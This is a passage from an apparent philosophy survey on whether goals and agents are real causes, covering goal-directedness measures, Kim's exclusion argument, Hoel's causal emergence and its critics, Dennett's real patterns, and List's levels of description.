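Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their objections are examples intended as counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues' definition. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is equally good for finding it, so the definition can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that wanders at random. The same problem arises for a stone that can't move and for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

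The measure handles all three cases better than the objection suggests. The mouse without cheese scores 0, as does the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but object that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they are equal because none provides evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that MacDermott and colleagues' proof covers the black hole, since the mouse's choice can lead to different states with the same utility. But the definition still gives 0, because all policies have the same expected utility. The score could change if the modeller also recorded which way the mouse fell and made the mouse's utility depend on it, which supports their more general point that the result depends on how somebody sets up the model.

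Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice shows how hard the calculation can be. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, a modeller has to solve a game, and the work can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what anyone can measure in practice but, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

A more serious objection is that goals can be specified in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. If two of these goals would lead to the same actions in every situation we have observed, all the measures in this section will score them equally.

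Experiments can distinguish between some candidate goals. We could swap the cheese for a different piece, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs. A measure can also favour one level of detail. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid, when the goal was large, the nearest squares predicted the agent's path better than the whole goal did. But no finite set of experiments can exclude every more detailed goal. We may therefore have good evidence that a mouse is pursuing something to do with cheese without fully knowing what it wants.

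Rajcic and Søgaard argue against trying to settle this by looking inside the system, because the same goal can be implemented in many different ways. They tested this on up to 1,000 small neural networks, each of which had learned one of two simple classification tasks. They used a second program to predict each network's task from its weights, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, though they allow that the second program may have been unsuited to the job. The experiment seems to show more about reading raw weights than about goals. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably reveal which one each had learned. The 2026 study of language model agents looked at internal activity during a task, which is also different evidence from weights.

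They add that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese in a maze while noticing only that it is looking for something yellow. This makes it hard to read the whole goal from the mouse's brain, but it is less of a problem for measures based on what the mouse brings about. Putting a yellow sponge in the maze would show whether the mouse follows the colour or the cheese.

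Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show only how a system relates to the framework used to model it, and they propose studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations with many agents instead. They are right that every measure here needs somebody to choose the possible goals, the variables and the rival description. But once those choices are made, the result depends on the system. Anyone who uses MacDermott and colleagues' model of the mouse will get 0.19 if the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and 0 if it wanders at random.

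## Whether high-level variables do causal work of their own

A mouse's liking for cheese can help us predict where the mouse goes, but a good predictor isn't always a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Someone could accept every result about prediction and still say that neurons move the mouse's legs, while its wants and expectations only indicate what the neurons are doing.

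### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this worry its best-known form, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Suppose a mouse expects cheese on the right and runs right. Its expectation supervenes on the state of its brain, so the expectation can't change unless the brain does. Kim's argument then needs four premises:

- The expectation is distinct from the brain state on which it supervenes.
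- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of the mouse's legs is a physical event, and the brain state suffices for it.
- If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, unless the event is overdetermined, as a death is when two bullets hit the heart at the same moment.
- The mouse's run is not overdetermined in this way.

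It follows that the expectation doesn't cause the run. The same problem arises if the expectation is supposed to cause another mental state, such as surprise at an empty square. The surprise also supervenes on a brain state, so Kim argues that the expectation could cause the surprise only by causing that brain state, which already has a sufficient physical cause.

A reductionist can reject the first premise and say that the expectation is identical to the brain state. The expectation then causes the run, but it does nothing that the brain state doesn't do. Rejecting the second premise means accepting that physics alone sometimes can't explain how a leg moves. Some philosophers reject the fourth because the expectation and the brain state, unlike the two bullets, don't occur together by chance. But the most influential objections are to the third premise.

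The argument seems to prove too much, since the brain state supervenes on the states of particles and so should lose its causal role too. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) describes the worry that all causal power would "drain away" to the lowest level. Kim replied that his argument concerns two properties of the same thing, not a whole and its parts, so it does not deny that a ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its molecules can do.

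### A pigeon that pecks at red

In a 1992 reply, Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Being scarlet is enough to make the triangle red and to make the pigeon peck, so the exclusion argument implies that the triangle's redness plays no causal role. This seems backwards, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means that it includes what the effect required and leaves out what made no difference. By this standard, the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red, since "scarlet" is too specific and "coloured" is too general.

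Christian List and Peter Menzies made the idea exact in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). On their definition, a property makes a difference to an effect if two conditions hold:

- in the nearest possible situations where the property is present, the effect occurs
- in the nearest possible situations where the property is absent, the effect doesn't occur.

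To apply this to the pigeon, suppose somebody draws a scarlet card from a box and shows it to the bird. The nearest possible situations are those in which she draws any card in the box.

| The pigeon pecks at | Other cards in the box | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anything red | Crimson and blue | Red, but not scarlet |
| Anything red | Blue only | Both red and scarlet |
| Only scarlet things | Crimson and blue | Scarlet, but not red |

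In the first row, the pigeon would have pecked at the crimson card, so it might have pecked even if the card hadn't been scarlet. Scarlet therefore fails the second condition. Red passes, because the pigeon pecks at both red cards and ignores the blue one. If the box has no crimson card, any card that isn't scarlet is blue, so scarlet passes too. In the last row, red fails the first condition because the pigeon would have ignored the crimson card.

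List and Menzies conclude that whether one level excludes the other depends on the facts of the case. When a high-level property makes a difference to an effect, it excludes its low-level realiser if the effect would still occur in some of the nearest situations where that realiser is absent. They call such a causal relation realisation-insensitive. The relation between the mouse's expectation and its run is probably of this kind. If one of the mouse's neurons had fired a millisecond later, its exact brain state would have been different, but it would still have expected cheese on the right and run there, so the expectation made a difference to the run and the exact brain state didn't.

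James Woodward's account of causation leads to a similar result. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. But an intervention on X must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and nobody can change the mouse's expectation without changing its brain, which also drives its legs. Woodward proposed an exception for whatever X supervenes on, since we can't hold that fixed while changing X. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject any such exception made only to allow high-level causes. The exception seems reasonable, though. Any change in a room's temperature also changes the motion of the molecules, so without the exception we couldn't say that raising the temperature turns off the heater.

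A defender of Kim can reply that "cause" in his argument means something that produces its effect, as a push produces a movement, rather than something that makes a difference to it. The exact brain state did send signals to the legs, even though a slightly different state would have done the same. The difference-making argument shows that a sufficient physical cause needn't exclude a high-level one if causes are difference-makers, but not that an expectation produces anything in Kim's sense.

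The answer also depends on how precisely we describe the effect. The expectation explains why the mouse went right, but probably not why its left front paw landed exactly where it did. The expectation may be too general to explain the paw's exact position, which may depend on details of the brain state.

### Effective information

List and Menzies's test gives a yes or a no. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a quantity in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). Their effective information measures how much a system's present state tells us about its next one when an experimenter sets the present state at random, giving every state the same chance. If the system has n states,

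EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̄ⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the chance of going from state i to state j, and p̄ⱼ is the average of that chance over all the starting states. The result is in bits. It is high when different states lead reliably to different effects, and low when effects are random or when many states have the same effect.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it jumps at random to one of those three, including the one it is already in. State 4 always stays put. If the experimenter gives each state a chance of one quarter, the system is equally likely to end up in any of the four. Setting it to state 4 raises the chance of state 4 from 1/4 to 1, which contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Setting it to state 1, 2 or 3 raises the chance of each of those states from 1/4 to 1/3, which contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The average is

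(0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call the fourth state B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If the experimenter now sets A and B half the time each, the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one. Hoel and his colleagues call this causal emergence and measure it by the difference, here 0.19 bits.

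Hoel explains the gain by comparing it to error correction. In *Now published my new theory of emergence*, a post on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective, he treats large-scale descriptions as encodings that reduce uncertainty about what causes what, much as a phone encodes a signal to protect it from noise. In the four-state system, the noise affects only which member of A comes next, and the coarse description leaves that out.

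According to the review *Emergence* (2025), Klein and colleagues applied the measure to protein interaction networks from more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. *Emergence* adds that researchers must choose a coarse-graining before computing the measure, and that large systems are hard to handle.

### Where the extra information comes from

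Three of the four states in the four-state example belong to A, so the experimenter set A three-quarters of the time with the detailed description but only half the time with the coarse one. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the whole effect comes from this change, which he calls a "normalization issue". His example, taken from Hoel, has eight states, seven of which lead to state 1 while the eighth leads back to itself. The detailed description has about 0.54 bits of effective information, and merging the seven states raises this to 1 bit.

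The table shows what happens to the four-state system if the experimenter uses the same chances for both descriptions.

| Chance of setting each of states 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of setting state 4 | Information in the four-state description | Information in the two-state description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions are equally informative in each row. Causal emergence appears only if we compare the detailed description in the first row with the coarse one in the second. Aaronson points out that when the distributions match, the exact state is always at least as informative as the coarse state, because the coarse state can be worked out from the exact one.

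Hoel argues in his defence that each level should have its own interventions. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we give "on" and "off" equal weight rather than weighting them by the number of atoms in the switch. This is a good reason to measure the switch that way, but it doesn't give the coarse description an advantage over the detailed one. An experimenter who sets the switch on half the time could also record every atom without losing information.

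Hoel (2016) connects the idea with a channel's capacity, the most information a sender can transmit through it by choosing the best mixture of signals. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee reply in *Causal Emergence* (2022) that a sender may transmit less than the channel's capacity. If nothing in nature sets A and B equally often, the four-state system has only a potential for causal emergence.

### Merging states with different effects

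States 1, 2 and 3 in the example have exactly the same effects, so merging them is harmless. But maximising effective information can also merge states with different effects. Eberhardt and Lee found a three-state system in which it merges two states even though we would have to move 40% of the probability in one state's distribution of effects to match the other's.

The theory defines the effect of an intervention on a merged state as the average of its members' effects, weighted equally. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to assuming that every intervention on total cholesterol changes LDL and HDL in equal proportions. In the earlier cholesterol example, a total of 2 went with a heart disease risk of 4, 2 or 0, depending on the mixture. Equal weights make the high-level intervention well-defined by giving it an average risk of 2, but that average isn't useful to a doctor who prescribes a diet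 that raises only LDL, because the risk will then be 4.

The equal weights could describe someone who doesn't know which member state she is producing. Joe Dewhurst argues in *Causal emergence from effective information* (2021) that the measure supports only an epistemic form of emergence, in which a coarse intervention is more informative to an investigator. Eberhardt and Lee add that such an investigator might know enough to prefer other weights, and that different weights could pick out different coarse descriptions.

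They also object that the result can depend on how often we look at the system, even in a simple deterministic case. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and states 3 and 4 do not change. If we look after every step, the four-state description has 1.5 bits of effective information, more than any coarser one. If we look after every second step, states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 3. The four-state description then has 0.81 bits, and merging the first three states gives 1 bit. The same system is therefore causally emergent when we look every second step, but not when we look every step.

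Eberhardt and Lee prefer to merge states only when their effects are the same or nearly the same, which they note matches Yablo's idea of a proportional cause. They also recommend coarse-graining causes and effects separately, which Hoel's measure doesn't allow. For example, predicting exactly where a football will cross the goal line requires a very precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether to dive left or right can use a much coarser one.

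### Hoel's revised theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* replaces effective information with measures of a cause's sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that its effect follows when it occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't occur without it. Hoel calls the versions of these for a whole system determinism and specificity. Determinism is how predictable the next state is from the present one, and specificity is how little the effects of different states overlap. Both range from 0 to 1, and he scores a description by adding them and subtracting 1.

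In the four-state system with equal chances, specificity is 1 but determinism is 0.41, so the score is 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and merging state 3 with them raises it to 1. Hoel's earlier theory picked one best level, whereas the new one divides the causal work among the levels on a path from the most detailed description to the coarsest useful one. Here the four-state description contributes 0.41, the three-state description adds 0.17 and the two-state description adds 0.42.

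This addresses Eberhardt and Lee's complaint that the earlier theory could not account for intermediate levels, which matter in sciences from biology to economics. However, the contributions can depend on the path. Merging states 2 and 3 first would give the same numbers in this symmetrical case, but other cases may give different numbers. Hoel leaves it to future work to combine paths that don't fit together.

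The revision also does better in the example of the person who looks only every second step. The two-state description now gets the highest score, 1, however often she looks. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't show that the choice of time step never matters.

Hoel claims that the new measures show causal emergence even when the coarse distribution is derived directly from the detailed one, as Aaronson demands. One of his examples has eight states in two groups of four. The system never leaves the group it starts in, and all states in a group have the same effects. If all eight states are equally likely, the current state gives exactly 1 bit of information about the next state in both descriptions, so effective information shows no emergence. The new score is 1/3 for the eight-state description and 1 for the two-state description.

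The score based on determinism and specificity is the number of bits divided by log₂ n, the most that n states could carry. One bit therefore scores 1/3 with eight states and 1 with two states. When the two distributions match, the coarse description never has more bits, so any gain in this score comes from the smaller divisor. The coarse description uses its states more efficiently without providing more information about what will happen.

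The individual measure of necessity is more promising. Suppose we care only about whether the four-state system's next state is in A. State 2 is sufficient for this, since it always leads to A, but it isn't necessary, because the system also reaches A from states 1 and 3. If we exclude state 2 and make the other three equally likely, the chance that the next state is in A is still two thirds. Being in A, by contrast, is both sufficient and necessary for being in A at the next step. State 2 is like the scarlet card, and A is like red. A has this advantage under any choice of weights that gives every state some chance, and the advantage doesn't come from dividing by the number of states.

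Hoel discards coarse descriptions whose dynamics are inconsistent with the detailed ones, which rules out many bad ways of merging states. But in another of his examples, each final group contains one state whose transition probabilities differ from the rest, so an intervention on the group can still be ambiguous.

Hoel thinks the revision handles Kim's argument better than his earlier theory because the higher level now adds to the causal work of the lower level instead of replacing it. But he acknowledges that the higher level adds nothing if each detailed state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. The exact states of an isolated system in classical mechanics behave like this. Hoel replies that a model with no uncertainty would have to cover the whole universe, leaving nobody outside it to intervene. However, Kim's second premise doesn't require anyone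 to intervene, so someone who accepts it can attribute the uncertainty in ordinary causal models to what those models leave out.

### From causal emergence to agents

In his essay *Agent Above, Atom Below*, Hoel applies his theory to agents, arguing that they, with their intentions and goals, can causally emerge from microscopic physics. In a comment on the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) forum, where he discussed the essay, he describes a more general idea that he calls causal fitting, in which a relation between small parts breaks down almost at once while a relation between large-scale states lasts. Living things are good candidates because they keep replacing their own material, and purposeful behaviour can reach the same end by different paths.

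Suppose a woman decides in January to visit her sister in December. By December, many of the atoms that were in her body in January have left it. Tracing the visit to particular atoms would be hopeless, since she would have gone even if she had eaten different meals and so been made of different atoms. Her decision does make a difference to whether she goes. This supports Hoel's choice of level, but again because the effect is insensitive to the details, so List and Menzies's test would give the same result without any measure in bits.

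In *A Macro Agent and Its Actions* (2020), Albantakis and colleagues simulated an agent with a small neural network. They used integrated information theory, in which Φ measures how much a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. They computed Φ for different sets of the network's elements and at different levels of detail. It was highest at a macro level, where groups of elements counted as single units. On their approach, this result identifies the agent's causal border and the right level for describing it. They then used a related method to ask which earlier states caused particular actions.

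The simulation shows that, by this measure, a system's causal structure can be strongest at a coarse level, but one small network can't show how often this happens in animals. The result also depends on the postulates of integrated information theory. Under one of them, only the level with the most integrated information counts, and Hoel describes this postulate as perhaps the most controversial.

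Neither measure tests for goals. The four-state system is causally emergent on both versions of Hoel's theory, but it only jumps between states in one group or stays still in the other. Its behaviour does not adapt when the consequences change, so it would not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test. High-level causation may be necessary for an agent's intentions to matter, but establishing that it exists does not show which high-level causes are intentions.

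### Whether agents have laws of their own

Ohmura and colleagues argue that a self-determining agent needs a higher level that has its own laws and can start an action before anything changes at the level below. They don't think a high-level variable that makes a difference is enough. In their view, using someone's goals to predict her actions doesn't explain how she initiates them.

They begin with a result that supports Kim. Let x be the lower-level state, v anything outside it that also matters, and X the high-level state, which a function b computes from x. Even if the law for the lower level mentions X, we can replace X with b(x):

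x_next = p(x, v, X) = p(x, v, b(x)) = p′(x, v)

X does not appear in the new law p′, so Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the lower level without affecting it. This follows only if a variable that we can eliminate from a law has no effects. We could rewrite a thermostat's law to use the individual energies of the air molecules instead of their average energy, but the heater would still depend on the average.

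To avoid this result, they add something that doesn't supervene on x. The system has several high-level functions and a changeable list of symbols that specifies an equation between those functions. It measures how far the equation is from being true and adjusts x to reduce the error. A second law changes the list. They call such a change a supervenient cause, and the second law plays the role of the "I" that initiates an act.

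For example, suppose a number x determines a function X that adds x to its input, and a number y determines a function Y that multiplies its input by y. At first, the list of symbols specifies that applying X and then Y must give the same result as applying Y and then X. If x is 5 and y is 1, both orders add 5 to the input, so the error is zero and x and y stay the same. Then the list changes to specify that applying X twice must give the same result as applying Y once. Applying X twice adds 10 and applying Y once adds nothing, so the error is now 10 and the system starts adjusting x and y.

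Ohmura and colleagues say that this breaks no physical law, because somebody could build such a system. They argue that Kim confused the claim that physical events have sufficient physical causes with the claim that events at one level have sufficient causes at the same level. The second claim is false of x and y, which move because of a list that neither determines.

But any built system has to store the list somewhere, for example as electric charges in a memory chip. Let z be the state of the chip. The list is then a function of z, and z follows physical laws like everything else in the machine. If the lower level includes z as well as x and y, we can replace the list with that function, just as we replaced X with b(x). By Ohmura and colleagues' argument, the list is then an epiphenomenon. It was independent of the lower level only because they had left the memory out of that level.

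They consider differences in hardware irrelevant to agency, and for many purposes they are right. The system would adjust x and y in the same way whether the list was stored in a chip or on paper tape. This independence from hardware makes the list a good difference-maker, like the mouse's expectation, but the list is still subject to physical laws. A programmer could use the list's update rule to predict when it will change, without knowing about the charges in the chip. That rule is a regularity stated in high-level terms, and it holds because the chip stores and processes symbols reliably.

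*A Simple Hierarchical Causality Primer* (Gebbie, 2026) describes influence from above in a way that fits this reading. A higher-level institution or role restricts what its lower-level parts may do, but only through some channel, such as a rule or an incentive. A regulator might ban a kind of trade by changing the software that accepts orders. We couldn't learn about the ban from the total number of trades, so the higher level involves more than a summary of what the traders do. Still, the ban works through ordinary events in offices and computers.

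Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, goes further in the opposite direction from Ohmura and colleagues. He describes an agent's choice as a point where the large-scale description stops determining what happens next. Two people could be alike in every known large-scale respect, yet one opens a door and the other doesn't, because of small differences inside them. Each exact history obeys the laws of physics. On this account, a choice shows that an approximate high-level law has stopped working, not that a high-level law has taken over from physics.

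Rovelli's account allows very simple agents. In his model, a hot object occasionally gives some heat to one of several cold objects, and this counts as choosing between alternatives. The object doesn't respond to the consequences of its choices, so the model explains how large-scale histories can branch but not how a goal can guide the branching. Everyday decisions also often follow from what we know about a person at the large scale, as when someone who always takes the train takes it again.

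Ohmura and colleagues' model is better at explaining guidance, since its list specifies what the system will try to achieve. But to support laws that are independent of physics, they would need two machines in the same physical state, including their memories and surroundings. The machines' lists would then have to change differently, for reasons that only the higher-level law could explain. That would contradict the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, which they want to keep.

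## The case that agents are real at their own level

Agents could be real without having laws independent of physics. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a view of this kind about beliefs and wants, which he compares to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, and philosophers disagree about whether such points are real or just useful fictions. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help us represent real forces, and Dennett thinks beliefs do for a similar reason, because they help us predict what people do.

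### Patterns with noise

Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on across each row. This would give five black squares, but the program also added random noise. The noise ranges from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the noisiest, where nobody can see any squares.

Someone could send one of these pictures by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. According to Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds that description.

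We can calculate how much the rule saves if each dot has a probability p of being the wrong colour. The best code for the exceptions needs about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

on average, and stating the rule takes a few more.

| Noise | Average number of wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before counting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
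| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

A pattern can therefore be real even if a quarter of the dots don't fit it. In the last row, stating the rule makes the description longer, so the squares are not a real pattern in that picture, although the same program printed it.

The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time also passes this test. If we already know where the cheese was each day, listing a hundred of the mouse's choices takes 100 bits, but recording "it went to the cheese" plus the exceptions takes about 72. MacDermott and colleagues' score measures the same saving in different units.

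Dennett requires the code to work for any picture of 900 dots, which rules out naming the six pictures A to F and sending a single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so their names would be as long as the full list.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it can predict every cell perfectly.

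Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further down and to the right. If it doesn't run into anything, we can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 cells down and 100 to the right, without working out what any cell does in between. No cell ever moves, so we can describe this motion only by treating the glider as an object.

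People have shown how to build a computer in the Game of Life out of gliders and similar parts. A version that could also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess. Someone who knew only the rule for cells could predict its next move by following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who realised it was playing chess could just look for a good move. That prediction could be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine, but it would take far less work.

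The chess player breaks no rule of the grid, and nothing about the grid is hidden. It doesn't need a second law of the kind Ohmura and colleagues demand. Dennett also denies that beliefs are mere by-products without causal powers. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to its readers affects the size of the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters, so the belief has an effect on the crowd.

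### When two observers find different patterns

Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in the picture with 33% noise. Jones uses the simple rule and expects to lose a third of his bets. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he loses only 5%, but his calculations take much longer. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich, perhaps faster than Brown, because he can place more bets. Dennett counts both patterns as real. Which one to use depends on how much the errors matter and how much work the calculations take. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

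Barzegar and colleagues likewise say that data always contain competing patterns, so an agent that models its surroundings needs criteria for choosing between them, and its goals can supply some.

In another of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought such rival interpretations were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett objects that Jones and Brown sometimes predict different actions, and could even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. Each may be right on some occasions when the other is wrong, with no pattern in these successes that would help either of them improve. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs are really hers.

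Suppose, with invented numbers, that Jones and Brown each predict 100 choices Ella makes between two options. They agree and are right 80 times, agree and are wrong 6 times, and disagree 14 times, with each right in 7 of those. Each is therefore right 87 times. Recording her choices takes about 56 bits with either interpretation, instead of 100 with neither. Using both, and treating their disagreements as coin tosses, takes only about 45 bits, so each has found something the other missed. The combined method predicts Ella better, but it doesn't give her a single coherent set of beliefs, so it supports Dennett's conclusion more than it undermines it.

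### Whether this is realism

Dennett calls his view mild realism, but he declines to say whether it is a kind of realism or instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only tools for prediction. Whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but if several exist, he lets the observer choose among them.

Dennett rejects Richard Rorty's view that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. He also rejects Jerry Fodor's stronger realism, which holds that beliefs are real only if neuroscientists could find the same pattern, with less noise, in brain structures. He illustrates his answer with another set of pictures, which start as black dots scattered around five positions. A simple process repeatedly makes small groups of dots match their majority. Fairly sharp bars appear,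 although no rule about ten black and ten white dots produced them.

One objection is that the test lets in too many patterns. The clearest picture consists of nine blocks, five black and four white. A description that uses the rule for only the first block and lists the other 800 dots one by one is still shorter than the full list. The same is true for any selection of blocks, so 511 patterns pass the test. The extra patterns are harmless here because they are all parts of the full pattern, but they show that a pattern can be "real" in Dennett's sense without being the best or only one.

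The philosophers of science James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter standard in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Roughly, a real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which someone found it and capture something we couldn't otherwise track. The first block alone fails this test, because the full pattern already covers it. The pattern doesn't have to be useful to humans, as long as something could detect it from a physically possible point of view. David Wallace, in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), ties the existence of large-scale things such as tigers to how well theories that include them explain and predict. On either view, agents are as real as tigers if theories that include agents do equally well.

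Millhouse (2021) also finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism, and looks instead at how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to compute a faithful interpretation. This seems to exclude Putnam's rock, which counts as a computer only because someone assigned a state to each moment by hand. A program that did the same for a long calculation would need a very long list of these assignments.

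### Levels of description and levels of reality

Christian List's *Levels* (2019) offers a more general theory, in which a level of description consists of a language and a set of possible worlds. Each world settles whether each sentence in the language is true, and settles nothing beyond what those sentences imply. A world at the level of psychology might settle whether the mouse wants cheese but not where each of the mouse's particles is. A physicist would consider this world incomplete, but List stresses that it contains all the facts at its own level.

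A supervenience map assigns a higher-level world to each lower-level one. Many lower-level worlds can map to the same higher-level world, and at least one must map to each. The maps can be chained, so if psychology supervenes on biology and biology on physics, psychology supervenes on physics. Levels needn't form a single sequence. Biology and geology presumably both supervene on physics, but neither supervenes on the other. The framework also allows there to be no lowest level. In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz correct what they consider minor defects in the framework and adapt it for the philosophy of science.

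List defines a level of reality in the same way but without the language, as a set of possible worlds connected to other such sets by maps. Each level of description picks out a level of reality, and two languages can describe the same worlds differently. He argues that anyone who takes a language at face value must accept that one of its worlds is the actual one. But we can't tell from this argument which languages to take at face value. We could invent a language in which "the rock wants to block the pipe" means that the rock fits the pipe. Its sentences would be true or false, and its worlds would supervene on physics, but we wouldn't have discovered that rocks have wants.

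In *Levels of reality*, Heil objects that people believe in levels of being because they assume they can read off features of the world from the ways they describe it. He argues that without this assumption, psychology and biology can remain sciences that don't reduce to physics, and there is no need to divide reality into levels. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) leaves open whether levels of explanation correspond to levels of reality.

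List defends taking psychology at face value with an indispensability argument. As *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) summarises it, something exists if the best theories in a discipline can't explain things without it. List thinks we should accept agents and their choices for the same reason physicists accept quarks. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), List adds that even everyday psychology explains human behaviour better than physics or neuroscience does, at least outside the laboratory.

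In *Levels*, List argues that even a complete physics probably couldn't replace psychology, even in principle. The sentences of a language can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But if there are infinitely many physical worlds, there are too many sets of worlds to number this way, so almost all of these sets have no physical sentence that describes them. Psychology describes sets of worlds too, such as those in which a mouse wants cheese. List thinks it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if physics had a sentence for every set that a higher-level science describes.

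This argument doesn't show that psychology is irreplaceable. The sentences of psychology can also be numbered in a list, so psychology needs only as many sets as physics could in principle describe, and those sets aren't chosen at random. "The average energy is 3" is a high-level statement with an obvious translation into statements about molecules. Such a translation is possible whenever the lower-level language can express the supervenience map. List's more modest point, that a translation could be far too long to use, is harder to dispute, but it makes agents indispensable only to beings with limited time and memory.

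### Alternatives at the agent's level

List uses his theory to argue that people can have genuine alternatives even if physics is deterministic. His example has six physical starting states and five moments. A smaller version with the mouse has four starting states and three moments. The letters stand for exact physical states, and the words describe the mouse and its surroundings at the agent's level.

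| Physical history | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a: pausing | e: heading right | i: in the right square |
| 2 | b: pausing | f: heading right | j: in the left square |
| 3 | c: pausing | g: heading left | k: in the left square |
| 4 | d: pausing | h: heading left | l: in the right square |

List says that something is possible at a given moment if it happens in some history that matches the actual one up to that moment. The physical histories never branch, because each exact state belongs to only one of them. If the mouse is in state a, heading right is physically possible but heading left is not. At the agent's level, all four histories begin with the mouse pausing, and it then heads right in two of them and left in the other two. Both actions are therefore possible at that level, although only one is physically possible.

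The table also shows that branching isn't enough for choice. When the mouse is heading right, its history branches again because it may slip on the ice and end up in the left square, but it doesn't choose to slip. A tossed coin can also have a deterministic physical history and a branching coarse-grained one. To distinguish choices from accidents, we need a theory of which events are actions.

The branching also depends on what the agent-level description includes. If the description included the mouse's hunger and where the mouse expects the cheese, and psychologists found that such a mouse always heads right, there would be no branch at the first moment. List accepts that determinism at the psychological level would challenge free will, and that new science could force us to give up his view.

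List could have avoided this risk by saying that someone can do otherwise if trying would lead her to succeed. He rejects this condition as too easy to satisfy, because a person with a deep obsession may never be able to try, even though she would succeed if she did. The causal definitions of agents need only a weaker notion of alternatives. Kenton and colleagues' model represents what would happen if the mouse went left, and what the mouse would do if somebody moved the cheese, even if the mouse always goes right. A mouse could therefore pass their test without having alternatives in List's sense.

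### Whether the branching is only missing information

*No Easy Compatibilism* argues that the branching reflects only a limit on what we know. If the mouse is in state a, it will head right. It would have headed left from state c, but it was never in state c. The article compares this to a video game in which a player seems to have two options because the same screen could come from two states of the code, each leading to a different result. If she learned which state the code was in, she would conclude that she had only one option.

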